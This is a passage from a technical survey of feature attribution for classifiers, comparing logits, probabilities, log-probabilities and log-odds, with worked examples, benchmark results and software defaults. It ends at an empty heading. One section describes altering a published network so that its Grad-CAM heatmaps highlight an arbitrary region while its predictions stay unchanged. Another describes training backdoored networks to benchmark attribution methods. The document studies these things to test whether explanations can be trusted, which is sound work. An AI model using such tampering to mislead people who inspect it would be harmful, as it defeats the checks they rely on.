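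Lerma and Lucas add that two training runs could produce networks with the same outputs but opposite rankings of features by logit gradient. For example, if two features each affect all the logits equally, neither affects the probabilities, but the first could have a much larger logit gradient than the second in one network and a much smaller one in the other. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which applies an attribution method called DeepLIFT, had already described such features. It proposes subtracting from each weight in the last layer its average over the classes, which gives these features an attribution of zero without changing the probabilities.

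### Six additive models with the same predictions

Zhang and colleagues studied the problem in generalized additive models, where each class's logit is a sum of curves, one for each feature. People like these models because they can read a feature's effect directly from its curve. The curves also determine the attributions, since for both the Shapley value and integrated gradients, a feature's attribution is the height of its curve at the input minus the height at the baseline.

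Zhang and colleagues built six toy models with one feature and three classes. All three curves rise in the first model, all three fall in the second, and some rise while others fall in the third. Of the remaining models, one has two curves that fall before all three rise, one has a large drop in the middle, and one has oscillations. All six make identical predictions. As the feature increases, the probability of class A rises and those of B and C fall. Someone looking at the third model's curves would probably conclude that the probabilities of both A and B rise.

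Additive models are ambiguous in another way too. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* that adding a constant to one feature's curve and subtracting it from another's leaves the model's output unchanged. The attributions don't change either, because the constant cancels when we subtract each curve's height at the baseline. A shared function g(x) cancels only if it has the same value at the input and the baseline.

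To choose among equivalent models, Zhang and colleagues propose two axioms:

- Monotonicity: a class's curve must not rise where the class's log-probability falls on average, or fall where it rises. The average is over inputs that share the feature's value.
- Smoothness: among all models with the same predictions, the curves should have the least quadratic variation (the sum of their squared slopes and jumps), so that they contain no unnecessary jumps.

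A suitable shift always exists. Suppose that changing one feature changes the logit of class j by δⱼ and its probability from pⱼ to pⱼ′. Then

log(pⱼ′ / pⱼ) = δⱼ − log Σ pₖ exp(δₖ)

The last term is the same for every class, even after averaging over inputs, so subtracting it from every δⱼ gives each class a change with the correct sign.

The correction, called Additive Post-Processing for Interpretability (API), works on one feature and one step of its curves at a time. It subtracts the average slope over the classes, unless this would give some class a slope of the wrong sign. In that case, it uses the closest shift that satisfies monotonicity. The correction doesn't change the model's predictions or its accuracy.

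In the example classifier, API gives A the logit effects (1, 0, −1) and leaves C at (−1, 1, 0). It gives B (0, 0, 0), so B no longer appears important. But A's effect on class 2 now has zero slope, even though A lowers the probability of class 2 when C is absent. The monotonicity axiom allows this because it rules out only slopes of the wrong sign.

Zhang and colleagues then applied API to a model of infant deaths trained on nearly four million US births from 2011. The model has 85 features and 12 classes: survival, the ten leading causes of death, and all other causes. The usual practice is to set the logit of the most common class, here survival, to zero and plot the other curves relative to it. In these plots, all 11 curves for causes of death fall as birth weight rises to 3 kg, and as the Apgar score (a rating of the newborn's condition from 0 to 10) rises to 9. A medical expert who saw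 the plots asked why the risk did not differ more by cause.

After the correction, the causes did differ. The smallest babies had a higher risk of dying from complications of preterm birth but a lower risk of dying in accidents. The risk from congenital malformations peaked at about 1.5 kg and fell again for smaller babies. Medical experts confirmed these birth-weight patterns. The risk from respiratory distress peaked at Apgar scores of 3 to 4.

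The original curves correctly showed each risk relative to survival, but that ratio can go up while the risk itself goes down if survival falls even faster. Zhang and colleagues did not run a controlled test of whether readers draw better conclusions from the corrected curves. The curves also describe a model that often picks the wrong class. On a version of the data that kept only 1% of the surviving infants, its accuracy averaged over the 12 classes was 24%, about the same as a more flexible model's 25%.

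### Gradients and heatmaps that anyone can change

The same freedom exists in deep networks. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function g(x) to every logit adds the gradient of g to every logit's gradient but does not change the loss or its gradient. For any given image, one can therefore choose g so that a logit's gradient map shows any pattern.

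Lerma and Lucas made such a change in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They started from VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and used Grad-CAM, which makes a heatmap by weighting a layer's internal feature maps by their average gradients. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer over all channels, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The altered network gives the same probabilities as the original for every image.

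The heatmap for the logit "soccer ball" highlighted the ball with the original network and the top left corner with the altered one. The same happened when Lerma and Lucas computed heatmaps for a maze pattern in the picture, or used a picture of a dog. Heatmaps based on the probabilities did not change. They show only a few pictures, but their argument holds for any image because the added term cancels in softmax.

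Further training would not repair the network, because the loss does not depend on the added term and so has no gradient with respect to it. Someone with access to a model repository could make this change, and users would not notice it by checking the model's predictions. Unlike earlier attacks on explanations, this one requires neither altered images nor retraining.

Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove a related result for HiResCAM. This method multiplies each activation in the last convolutional layer by the gradient of the class's logit and adds up the products over the channels. If the network ends in a linear layer without constant terms, the entries of the heatmap for class k add up exactly to that class's logit:

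oₖ = Σ (entries of heatmap k)

Adding the same matrix M to the heatmap of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged, for any M of the same size as the heatmaps. Each heatmap's sum, and hence each logit, increases by the sum of M's entries, and softmax gives the same probabilities when every logit increases by the same amount. The shift is more flexible than a single number for each image, because M can move credit from one location to another. If M's entries sum to zero, even the logits stay the same.

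The theorem shows that many sets of heatmaps are consistent with one prediction. It does not construct the networks that would produce them, but Lerma and Lucas's alteration yields one such network. The alteration would add the same matrix M, which is zero except in the top left corner, to every class's HiResCAM heatmap. Setpal and Liu's remedy, ContrastiveCAMs, removes M by subtracting the heatmaps of different classes from one another.

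Using probabilities avoids the shift, but gradients are still not fully reliable. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating wave to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its gradient greatly. Shapley values of the probabilities do not have this weakness because, by Biccari and colleagues' bound, two models with close outputs also have close Shapley values.

### Evidence from trained networks

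These proofs show that a large shared shift is possible, but a normal training run may not produce one. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why, if logit gradients can be arbitrary, they usually highlight sensible parts of an image.

Their hypothesis treats exp(oₖ(x)), up to a constant factor, as a measure of how common the image x is within class k. Adding g(x) to every logit changes this measure without changing the class probabilities. If the measure happens to resemble the real distribution of images, the gradients will highlight whatever makes an image typical of its class, and so look sensible without necessarily showing how the network distinguishes between classes.

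To test this, they trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They compared ordinary training with three variants. Score-matching improved the match between the measure and the real images, anti-score-matching made it worse, and the third variant penalised large gradients. They generated images by following the gradient of a class's logit from a random starting point, and checked how often a separate classifier recognised the intended class.

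| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score-matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

They also deleted the pixels with the smallest gradients and measured how well accuracy held up. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks were better at identifying pixels unimportant to the ordinary network than that network's own gradients were. This suggests that logit gradients reflect both the images and the classifier's decisions. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the shared shift, because the variants also differed in accuracy and their extra training terms could change the differences between classes.

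Setpal and Liu offer more indirect evidence. Some training methods penalise a network when its heatmap highlights the background instead of the object. If the network can shift all its heatmaps together, it may be able to reduce the penalty without relying less on the background. A two-class network with one logit cannot do this. On a two-class bird dataset with unfamiliar backgrounds, two such methods, GALS and EBL, raised accuracy from 42% to 54% and 51%. On ImageNet photographs with replaced backgrounds, they did no better than ordinary training, which reached 74.8%. Setpal and Liu suspect that the shared shift is largely to blame. Their other results make this less likely, because with finer heatmaps the two methods reached 75.2% and 75.8% on the same ImageNet test, against 74.7% for ordinary training.

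### What gradient descent does to the shared amount

The last layer of most classifiers computes each logit as oₖ = wₖ · h, where h is a vector of internal features and wₖ is the weight vector for class k. The average logit is then w̄ · h, where w̄ is the average of the weight vectors. The size of the shift that a network's logits can share therefore depends on w̄, and one can work out how training affects w̄.

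Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the log-probability of the correct class. Its gradient with respect to logit k is pₖ − yₖ, where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to wₖ is (pₖ − yₖ) h. Adding this up over the classes gives

Σ (pₖ − yₖ) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

Plain gradient descent changes each weight vector in proportion to its gradient, so the changes cancel and w̄ stays at its starting value. For example, if the probabilities are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and class 1 is correct, the weight vectors change in proportion to 0.6h, −0.5h and −0.1h, which sum to zero.

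Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, derive this result for language models and note that it also holds for gradient descent with momentum. The result is an example of a general link between symmetries and conserved quantities. According to *Neural Mechanics* (2020), if adding the same amount to every parameter in a group never changes the loss, continuous gradient descent preserves the sum of those parameters. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, prove that a softmax layer has exactly one independent conserved quantity per input feature, the sum of that feature's weights over the classes. Many conserved quantities drift when training takes steps of finite size, but these sums do not, because they are plain sums of weights.

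If the example classifier had learned its weights by plain gradient descent starting from zero, each feature's weights would sum to zero across the classes. For example, they could be (1, 0, −1) for A and (0, 0, 0) for B. B's weights of (3, 3, 3) could only come from different starting values or a different training method.

Networks usually start from small random weights instead of zeros. The average of m independent random vectors is about 1/√m as long as one of them, which is 3% for 1,000 classes, 10% for 100 and 58% for 3. Srinivas and Fleuret trained their CIFAR-100 networks by gradient descent with momentum, so the average weight vector in the ordinary network was unlikely to become large. This may partly explain their puzzle, because although a shared shift can be arbitrary in principle, cross-entropy training of this kind does not build one up in the last layer's weights.

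However, the result fixes w̄ but not h, so the average logit w̄ · h still varies with the input and can grow if training makes h larger. The loss does not depend on the average logit, so it does not counteract this. The result also does not protect against deliberate changes like Lerma and Lucas's.

More importantly, many networks are not trained by plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual method for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its past gradients. In an extreme version that uses only the gradients' signs, the steps in the example above would be proportional to 1, −1 and −1, which no longer sum to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that Adam's running measure is larger for more frequent words, so frequent and rare words get different step sizes.

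In one experiment, nine pairs of language models with 125 to 760 million parameters were trained, one model in each pair with Adam and the other with a variant that uses the same measure for every word. The average output vector was 63% to 82% as long as a typical output vector with Adam, but only 1% to 3% as long with the variant. The logits of an Adam-trained language model can therefore have a large part in common. We can't tell from these lengths alone how large the common part of an attribution is, because that also depends on how h changes between the baseline and the input.

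Weight decay also reduces the shared amount, because it shrinks all weights slightly at every step, and w̄ with them. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay rate of 0.0001, w̄ would fall to 37% of its starting length after 100,000 steps. Some language models use z-loss, which penalizes the squared logarithm of the softmax denominator. This penalty depends on the shared amount, so the logits are no longer free to shift. It pushes the denominator towards 1, which makes the logits resemble log-probabilities but does not make the average logit zero.

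The shared amount is also easy to remove after training. Before computing attributions, a user can subtract the average output vector from every output vector, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) applies the same subtraction after each training step, to prevent the logits from growing so large that rounding errors disrupt training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) notes that the subtraction makes the average logit zero for every input, however large the internal features become.

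Subtracting the average logit from every class's logit, for every input, makes a feature's logit attributions sum to zero over the classes, as its probability attributions do. In the example, this removes B's logit attributions, but A's attribution is 0 for the class 2 logit and −0.044 for the class 2 probability. They differ because the subtracted average weights all classes equally, whereas softmax compares each logit with an average weighted by the current probabilities.

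## Should attributions be computed on logits, probabilities or log-probabilities?

The best output depends on the purpose. Probabilities are the easiest to interpret, but they hardly change with a feature once the model is nearly certain. Logits can still change, but they include an amount shared by all classes that has no effect on the prediction. The log-probability and the one-vs-rest log-odds both remove this shared amount, and the log-odds also stay sensitive near certainty. However, the attributions for these two outputs do not generally sum to zero over the classes.

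### Four outputs for one class

The log-probability is the logarithm of a class's softmax probability. The one-vs-rest log-odds compare the class with all the others together. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula shows that each is the class's logit minus a comparison term:

log p꜀ = o꜀ − log Σ exp(oⱼ), summed over all classes

log [p꜀ / (1 − p꜀)] = o꜀ − log Σ exp(oⱼ), summed over all classes except c

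If every logit rises by the same amount, the comparison term rises by that amount too, so neither output changes.

| Output | Shift-invariant? | Attributions sum to zero over the classes? | Flattens near certainty? | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | No | No | No | Score with no fixed zero |
| Probability | Yes | Yes | Yes, near 0 and near 1 | Percentage points |
| Log-probability | Yes | No | Near 1 only | Logarithm of a factor on the probability |
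| One-vs-rest log-odds | Yes | Only with two classes | No | Logarithm of a factor on the odds |

The three-class example shows how much the choice matters. These are the Shapley values for class 2, rounded to three decimals:

| Output | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | +1 | +3 | +1 | +5 |
| Probability | −0.044 | 0 | +0.376 | +0.332 |
| Log-probability | −0.154 | 0 | +0.846 | +0.691 |
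| One-vs-rest log-odds | −0.217 | 0 | +1.597 | +1.380 |

A lowers the log-probability from log 0.333 = −1.099 to log 0.245 = −1.408 if it comes first, and doesn't change it if it comes after C. Its attribution is the average of −0.309 and 0, which is −0.154. The log-odds calculation works the same way. Only the logit gives A a positive attribution and B a nonzero one.

Attributions on the two logarithmic scales become factors when exponentiated, so completeness holds as a product instead of a sum. A multiplies the probability of class 2 by exp(−0.154) = 0.857, and C multiplies it by 2.329. Multiplying the base probability by both factors gives the final probability, 0.333 × 0.857 × 2.329 = 0.665. On the log-odds scale, A multiplies the odds by 0.805 and C by 4.937, which takes them from 0.5 (one to two) to 1.99.

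A's log-probability attributions for the three classes are +0.846, −0.154 and −1.154, which sum to −0.463. The sum is not zero because log-probabilities, unlike probabilities, do not have a constant total across classes.

Log-odds are convenient for logistic regression because they are a weighted sum of the features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) notes that the Shapley values then have a simple formula that needs only the coefficients and the features' averages. A given feature value gets the same attribution for everyone, but that attribution can correspond to very different changes in probability. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises 0.95 only to 0.98 and 0.01 only to 0.03. Any threshold on one scale has an equivalent on the other, so both scales can describe the same decisions.

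### Flattening near certainty

To see where the probability flattens, write Z for the sum of all the exponentials, so that p꜀ = exp(o꜀) / Z. Raising o꜀ increases both the numerator and Z, and the quotient rule gives

∂p꜀/∂o꜀ = [exp(o꜀) × Z − exp(o꜀)²] / Z² = p꜀ (1 − p꜀)

Raising another class's logit increases only Z:

∂p꜀/∂oₖ = −exp(o꜀) exp(oₖ) / Z² = −p꜀ pₖ

At p꜀ = 0.999, the first slope is 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.000999. This is about 250 times smaller than its maximum of 0.25, at p꜀ = 0.5. The slopes for the other classes are also tiny, because those classes share a probability of only 0.001. The next table shows how fast each output changes as the class's own logit rises.

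| Output | Slope at p = 0.001 | Slope at p = 0.5 | Slope at p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Log-probability | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| One-vs-rest log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The log-probability is therefore useful for explaining why a class is very unlikely, but it has the same weakness as the probability when the model is nearly certain of the class.

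The flattening of probabilities near 0 and 1 is sometimes useful. A feature that raises a probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 2.2. Someone who wants to know how strongly the features support the class may prefer the log-odds, but someone who has to act on the risk will usually care more about the second feature, which changes the probability far more.

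### When the outputs rank features differently

For the plain gradient, three of the four outputs always rank the features of an input in the same order. The log-probability and the log-odds are both increasing functions of the probability, so by the chain rule

∂ log p꜀ / ∂x = (1 / p꜀) × ∂p꜀/∂x

∂ log [p꜀ / (1 − p꜀)] / ∂x = [1 / (p꜀ (1 − p꜀))] × ∂p꜀/∂x

The factor in front is the same for every feature. Programs usually rescale a heatmap before displaying it, which cancels this factor, so the three heatmaps look identical. Only the logit can give a different heatmap. Flattening therefore affects comparisons between inputs more than the ranking of features within one input, unless the gradients become too small to compute accurately.

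Integrated gradients and the Shapley value combine effects from several points, and the factor relating a feature's effect on the probability to its effect on the log-probability differs between those points. Suppose a feature raises a class's probability from 0.50 to 0.55 if it is added first, but cuts it from 0.03 to 0.01 if it is added second. Its Shapley value is +0.015 for the probability and −0.50 for the log-probability. The signs differ because the fall is smaller than the rise in absolute terms but larger in relative terms, cutting the probability to a third.

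The heatmaps in Lerma and Lucas's comparison of logits and probabilities fit this analysis. For Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at one point, they could barely see a difference between the heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability. The heatmaps did differ for RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline.

### Temperature scaling

Many classifiers are overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing all the logits by a number T, which developers choose so that the probabilities match the frequencies observed in held-out data. This leaves the predicted class unchanged. By linearity, every logit attribution is also divided by T, so the ranking of the features stays the same. Probability attributions do not all shrink by the same factor, so their ranking can change.

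Take a classifier with three classes and two features, D and E, whose logits are all zero at the baseline. D lowers the logit of class 2 by 4, and E raises the logit of class 1 by 1. The Shapley values for class 1 are:

| Feature | Logit, T = 1 | Logit, T = 2 | Probability, T = 1 | Probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.157 | 0.138 |
| E | 1 | 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.121 |

Feature E matters more than D to the probability before the correction, but less after it. D gives class 1 a large lead over class 2 but none over class 3, whereas E gives it a small lead over both. At a low temperature, the probability depends mostly on the lead over the closest competing class, which favours E. As the temperature rises, it depends more on the sum of the leads, which favours D.

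The log-probability and the log-odds show the same reversal. With two features, the difference between the features' Shapley values equals the difference between the outputs with each feature alone, so any increasing function of the probability ranks the features in the same order. A study that attributes the probability, log-probability or log-odds should therefore report whether it applied temperature scaling first.

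### DeepLIFT's case for logits

DeepLIFT, like integrated gradients, explains the difference between the output and its value at a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend applying it to the layer before softmax or a sigmoid.

Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with both features at 0 in the baseline, where the probability is 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the probability is almost 1, and x₁ gets the whole increase of 0.5. If both features are 100, the probability is still almost 1, but each feature gets only 0.25. x₁ now contributes twice as much to the logit, 100 instead of 50, but half as much to the probability. They consider this misleading when people compare inputs.

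The halved number is still correct for the probability. In the second case, either feature alone would have been enough for near-certainty, so they share the credit. The example is a good argument for using logits, or log-odds, to compare the strength of evidence across inputs, but a weaker one for using them to explain the probability of one prediction.

To deal with the shared amount, Shrikumar and colleagues subtract from each contribution its average over all m classes:

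class-centred attribution of feature i for class c = φᵢ(o꜀) − (1/m) Σ φᵢ(oⱼ)

*Not Just a Black Box* had made the same correction to the weights of the last layer. The 2017 version corrects the finished attributions instead, so the network does not need to change. Class-centred attributions are shift-invariant, sum to zero over the classes and do not flatten when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1.

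A class-centred attribution can still have the wrong sign, because the average weights all classes equally, however unlikely they are. Suppose an image classifier with 1,000 classes gives a picture a probability of 0.5 for husky and almost 0.5 for malamute. A feature raises the husky logit by 2 and the malamute logit by 3, and leaves the other 998 unchanged. The average rise is only 0.005, so the class-centred attribution for husky is +1.995. But the probability of husky falls from 0.50 to 0.27, because the malamute logit rose more. The log-odds of husky fall by about 1, so an attribution computed on them has the correct sign.

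### Lerma and Lucas's case for probabilities

Lerma and Lucas say a classifier's real outputs can be seen either as the logits, with softmax just a convenient way of presenting them, or as the probabilities, with the logits only an intermediate step. They prefer the second view because training compares the probabilities with the correct answer. Even loss functions that take logits as input apply softmax internally before making this comparison.

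The loss also provides a more specific argument. If class c is correct, the cross-entropy loss is −log p꜀, and its gradient is

∂(loss)/∂x = −(1 / p꜀) × ∂p꜀/∂x

The gradient of the correct class's probability is enough to work out how a feature affects the loss, while the same calculation with logits needs the gradients for every class. This argument supports the log-probability even more directly, since the log-probability of the correct class is exactly minus the loss, so its attributions add up to the reduction in loss between the baseline and the input. Lerma and Lucas suggest the log-probability as a third option, though their preliminary tests showed few visible differences from the probability.

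Lerma and Lucas's advice depends on the attribution method. Grad-CAM and similar methods use gradients at a single point, which can vanish when the model is nearly certain, so logits may work better. Integrated gradients and RSI Grad-CAM also use gradients from earlier on the path from the baseline to the input, where the probability is still changing, so Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities. They add that integrated gradients should give the same attributions for any two networks with the same outputs, and that computing attributions on logits breaks this rule. This argument assumes that a classifier's outputs are its probabilities. If the logits are counted as the outputs, the rule holds for them too.

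A path method can still be numerically inaccurate when it attributes probabilities. In DeepLIFT's second example, the logit rises from 0 to 200 along the path, but almost the entire change in probability happens in the first 5% of it. The attributions should add up to 0.5. With 50 evenly spaced steps, each evaluated at its midpoint, they add up to 0.43, and with 20 steps to only 0.07. Attributing the logit gives the exact answer in a single step because the logit rises at a constant rate. Users who attribute probabilities should check that the attributions add up to the change in probability, and increase the number of steps if they don't.

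In *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko let the user choose the scale. Their method removes one feature at a time and measures the change in the probability, its logarithm or the log-odds, which they call the weight of evidence. In the three-class example, removing C from the full input lowers the probability of class 2 by 0.42, its logarithm by 1.44 bits and its log-odds by 2.62 bits. Removing A changes none of the three.

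### A test of Grad-CAM on ImageNet

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives an example of each problem. In a picture of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM's heatmap for the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the dog, while the heatmap for the probability did not. In another picture, an 18-layer network recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the heatmap for the probability failed while the one for the logit highlighted the animal.

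Rounding probably spoils the heatmap, since the small gradient alone would not do so once the program rescales the heatmap. Most networks use single-precision numbers, which cannot represent any value between about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸ and 1. The program therefore rounds p to 1, computes 1 − p as zero, and loses the part of the gradient that comes from the axolotl's own logit.

Cai's remedy, ReST, is to attribute the sum of the logit and the log-probability. When the model is nearly certain, the gradient of the log-probability vanishes but the gradient of the logit does not. Cai compared the outputs on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, using Grad-CAM to explain the predicted class. Each test either multiplies the image by its heatmap, to keep only the highlighted parts, or removes those parts, and then measures the class's probability again.

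| Output attributed | Drop in probability, highlighted parts only (lower is better) | Images whose probability rose (higher is better) | Drop in probability, highlighted parts removed (higher is better) | Size of heatmap (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 30.2% | 23.7% | 42.2% | 27.6 | 77.8 |
| Probability | 32.6% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 28.9 | 76.4 |
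| Logit plus log-probability | 18.7% | 33.8% | 51.9% | 38.8 | 77.1 |

(The last row comes from Cai's main results for Grad-CAM. The corresponding row in the comparison of outputs matches the results for another method, ShapleyCAM, but the numbers differ by less than 0.2.)

Logits did slightly better than probabilities on all five measures, even though the tests measure probabilities. Probabilities were slightly ahead on a sixth measure, the stability of the heatmap when only the highlighted parts remain. The sum did much better on the first three measures, but its heatmaps were about 40% larger than those for the logit. A larger heatmap keeps more of the image in the first test and removes more in the third, so it can improve both scores without being more accurate. Cai warns that a heatmap covering almost the whole image can get nearly perfect scores on some of these measures.

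The sum also has a theoretical drawback. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the sum by that amount, so anyone who can manipulate a logit heatmap can manipulate the sum's heatmap too. The one-vs-rest log-odds, which Cai did not test, avoid both problems. A program can compute them directly from the logits with the second formula at the start of this section, which avoids the rounding of 1 − p.

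### The backdoor benchmark

Tests that hide parts of an image do not establish which pixels the network used. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training networks to respond to a known pattern. The researchers blended this half-transparent pattern, the trigger, into 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as a fixed target class. After training, adding the trigger to a test image made the network predict the target class 99.8% to 100% of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

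An attribution method then explains why the network predicts the target class for an image with the trigger. The benchmark takes the method's highest-ranked pixels, as many as the trigger covers, and replaces them with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the target class. A second measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among those ranked highest.

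Yang and colleagues tested nine methods, each with logits and with probabilities, on small photographs (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and ImageNet. The better output differed by type of method:

- Methods based on a network's internal feature maps (Grad-CAM and FullGrad) generally did better with probabilities.
- Methods that add up gradients along a path (integrated gradients and three variants) did better with logits.
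- Methods based on gradients at the input (the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM) had no consistent preference for removing the target prediction, but located the trigger better with logits.

The preferences stayed the same whether the benchmark measured recovery of the prediction in logits or probabilities. The differences between the two outputs were smaller on datasets with more classes. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes, but the datasets also differ in image size and difficulty, and three datasets are too few to separate these explanations.

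These results are nearly the reverse of Lerma and Lucas's advice to use logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for path methods. Lerma and Lucas supported that advice with mathematical arguments and one set of example heatmaps, so the benchmark is stronger evidence on performance. But the benchmark does not refute their arguments, because nobody had added a misleading shared amount to the logits of these networks.

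The benchmark's design may also explain part of the result. An image with the trigger still contains the original object, such as a dog, which can appear in the target class's logit heatmap. Cai proves that Grad-CAM's heatmap for a probability subtracts the logit heatmaps of the other classes, which would remove the dog. Path methods may do worse with probabilities because a trigger that works almost every time probably makes the network nearly certain. The probability then changes over only a short part of the path, and with the 50 steps used here for integrated gradients, much of that change could fall between steps. The results might therefore differ for ordinary images and less confident predictions.

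Grad-CAM does better with probabilities on the benchmark, but slightly better with logits in Cai's ImageNet test. This difference fits the two examples above, since most ImageNet pictures have one main object and leave little for the subtraction to remove. Users who explain images with several objects have more reason to choose probabilities.

Yang and colleagues also ranked the nine methods against one another, supposedly using the better output for each type of method. But for the path methods, they report using logits in the main text and probabilities in the appendix. This discrepancy makes the ranking harder to interpret, though it does not affect the comparison of outputs.

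### Defaults in software

Many users never choose an output explicitly, and the default often depends on the model as well as the attribution tool.

| Tool | Output attributed by default | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, tree models | The model's raw output: logits or log-odds for most boosted trees, probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests | Request probabilities |
| SHAP, any function (Kernel SHAP) | Whatever the function returns | Request the logit link, which converts probabilities to log-odds |
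| Captum | Whatever the model returns, often logits in PyTorch | Add softmax to the model |
| Xplique | The last layer, often softmax in Keras | Select an earlier layer |
| LIME | Probabilities | Supply a different prediction function |

With SHAP, the same command can give attributions in log-odds for one model and in probabilities for another, so anyone comparing feature importances between a boosted model and a random forest should first convert both to the same scale. Kernel SHAP's logit link applies to each class's probability separately, so with three or more classes it gives one-vs-rest log-odds rather than the network's logits.

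Xplique does not use the layer before softmax by default, although DEEL, its developer, recommends that layer. Users can select it only for methods that use gradients. For methods that only observe the model's outputs, users have to supply a version of the model that returns logits.

The original description of Grad-CAM uses logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities. If a method satisfies completeness, a user can often tell which scale its attributions use by adding them to the base output. If the sum equals the predicted probability, the attributions are for probabilities. If it is negative or above 1, they are on another scale.

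### LIME and LIMEtree

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one input. It alters many copies of the input, for example by deleting words or covering parts of an image, and records the class probabilities for each copy. For each class the user asks about, it then fits a separate linear model that predicts the class's probability from which parts are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the attributions.

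These separate fits are consistent if they use the same copies, weights and features. Each feature's coefficients then sum to zero over the classes, because the fits satisfy linearity and give zero coefficients to a constant output, such as the sum of the class probabilities. In the three-class example, fitting all combinations of the features with equal weight and no penalty on large coefficients gives exactly the Shapley values for the probabilities.

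But LIME usually keeps only a few features to make the explanation short, and it selects them separately for each class. If it kept one feature per class in the example, it would choose C for classes 1 and 2, with coefficients −0.332 and +0.376, and A for class 3, with −0.199. A reader would learn that A lowers the probability of class 3, but not that most of this probability goes to class 1. C's two coefficients sum to +0.044 instead of zero because the explanation omits C's small effect on class 3.

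LIMEtree, proposed by Sokol and Flach in 2020, replaces the separate linear models with one regression tree that predicts the probabilities of several classes together. Each branch splits the altered copies by whether one part of the input is present, using the part that most reduces the total error over these classes. Each leaf contains the average probabilities of its copies, which sum to one if the tree covers all the classes.

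In the example, the tree would split on C first, since C changes the probabilities most:

| Leaf | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C absent | 0.499 | 0.289 | 0.212 |
| C present | 0.167 | 0.665 | 0.167 |

Splitting each leaf again on A would reproduce the classifier's probabilities exactly, including A's lack of effect on class 2 when C is present. A linear model has to average this with A's effect when C is absent. But the tree does not divide the change in output into one contribution per feature, and it can become too large to read when many features matter. LIMEtree is therefore better for showing how a few features affect several classes together than for giving a complete list of contributions.

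## What baseline suits an output that must sum to one?

All classes should share the same baseline, because otherwise a feature's probability attributions no longer sum to zero over the classes. The choice of baseline depends on the question. A baseline with a uniform prediction helps explain why the model's prediction is not uniform. A sample of typical inputs helps explain why the prediction differs from the average one. An example of a rival class helps explain why the model predicted one class rather than the other.

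### A base output near zero

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's score is near zero. By completeness, the attributions then add up to nearly the whole output, so readers can ignore the baseline. The researchers also want the baseline to contain no signal of its own. An imperceptibly altered picture of a microscope could score zero for "elephant", but attributions computed from that baseline could include traces of the picture. For image models, they suggest a black image.

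A model with independent outputs can follow this advice for each output separately. With average clouds and wind, the temperature model predicts a high of 0 °C if yesterday's temperature was −10 °C, and a low of 0 °C if it was 2.5 °C. Using these two baselines for the day in the earlier example gives the following attributions:

| Feature | High (°C) | Low (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud cover | −2 | +2 |
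| Wind speed | −1 | +1 |
| Yesterday's temperature | +24 | +14 |
| Total | +21 | +17 |

Each column now adds up to the prediction itself. But subtracting the columns no longer explains the difference between high and low, because subtraction only works if both use the same baseline. Here it would give yesterday's temperature an attribution of +10 °C instead of 0.

Zero is also an arbitrary target for many real-valued outputs. For example, 0 °C does not mean an absence of temperature. A typical state is often a more natural baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses the mean state of a simulated system, but warns that a mean state may never occur in reality, especially when there are many variables. Using many real states as baselines and averaging the attributions avoids this problem.

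### One baseline for all classes

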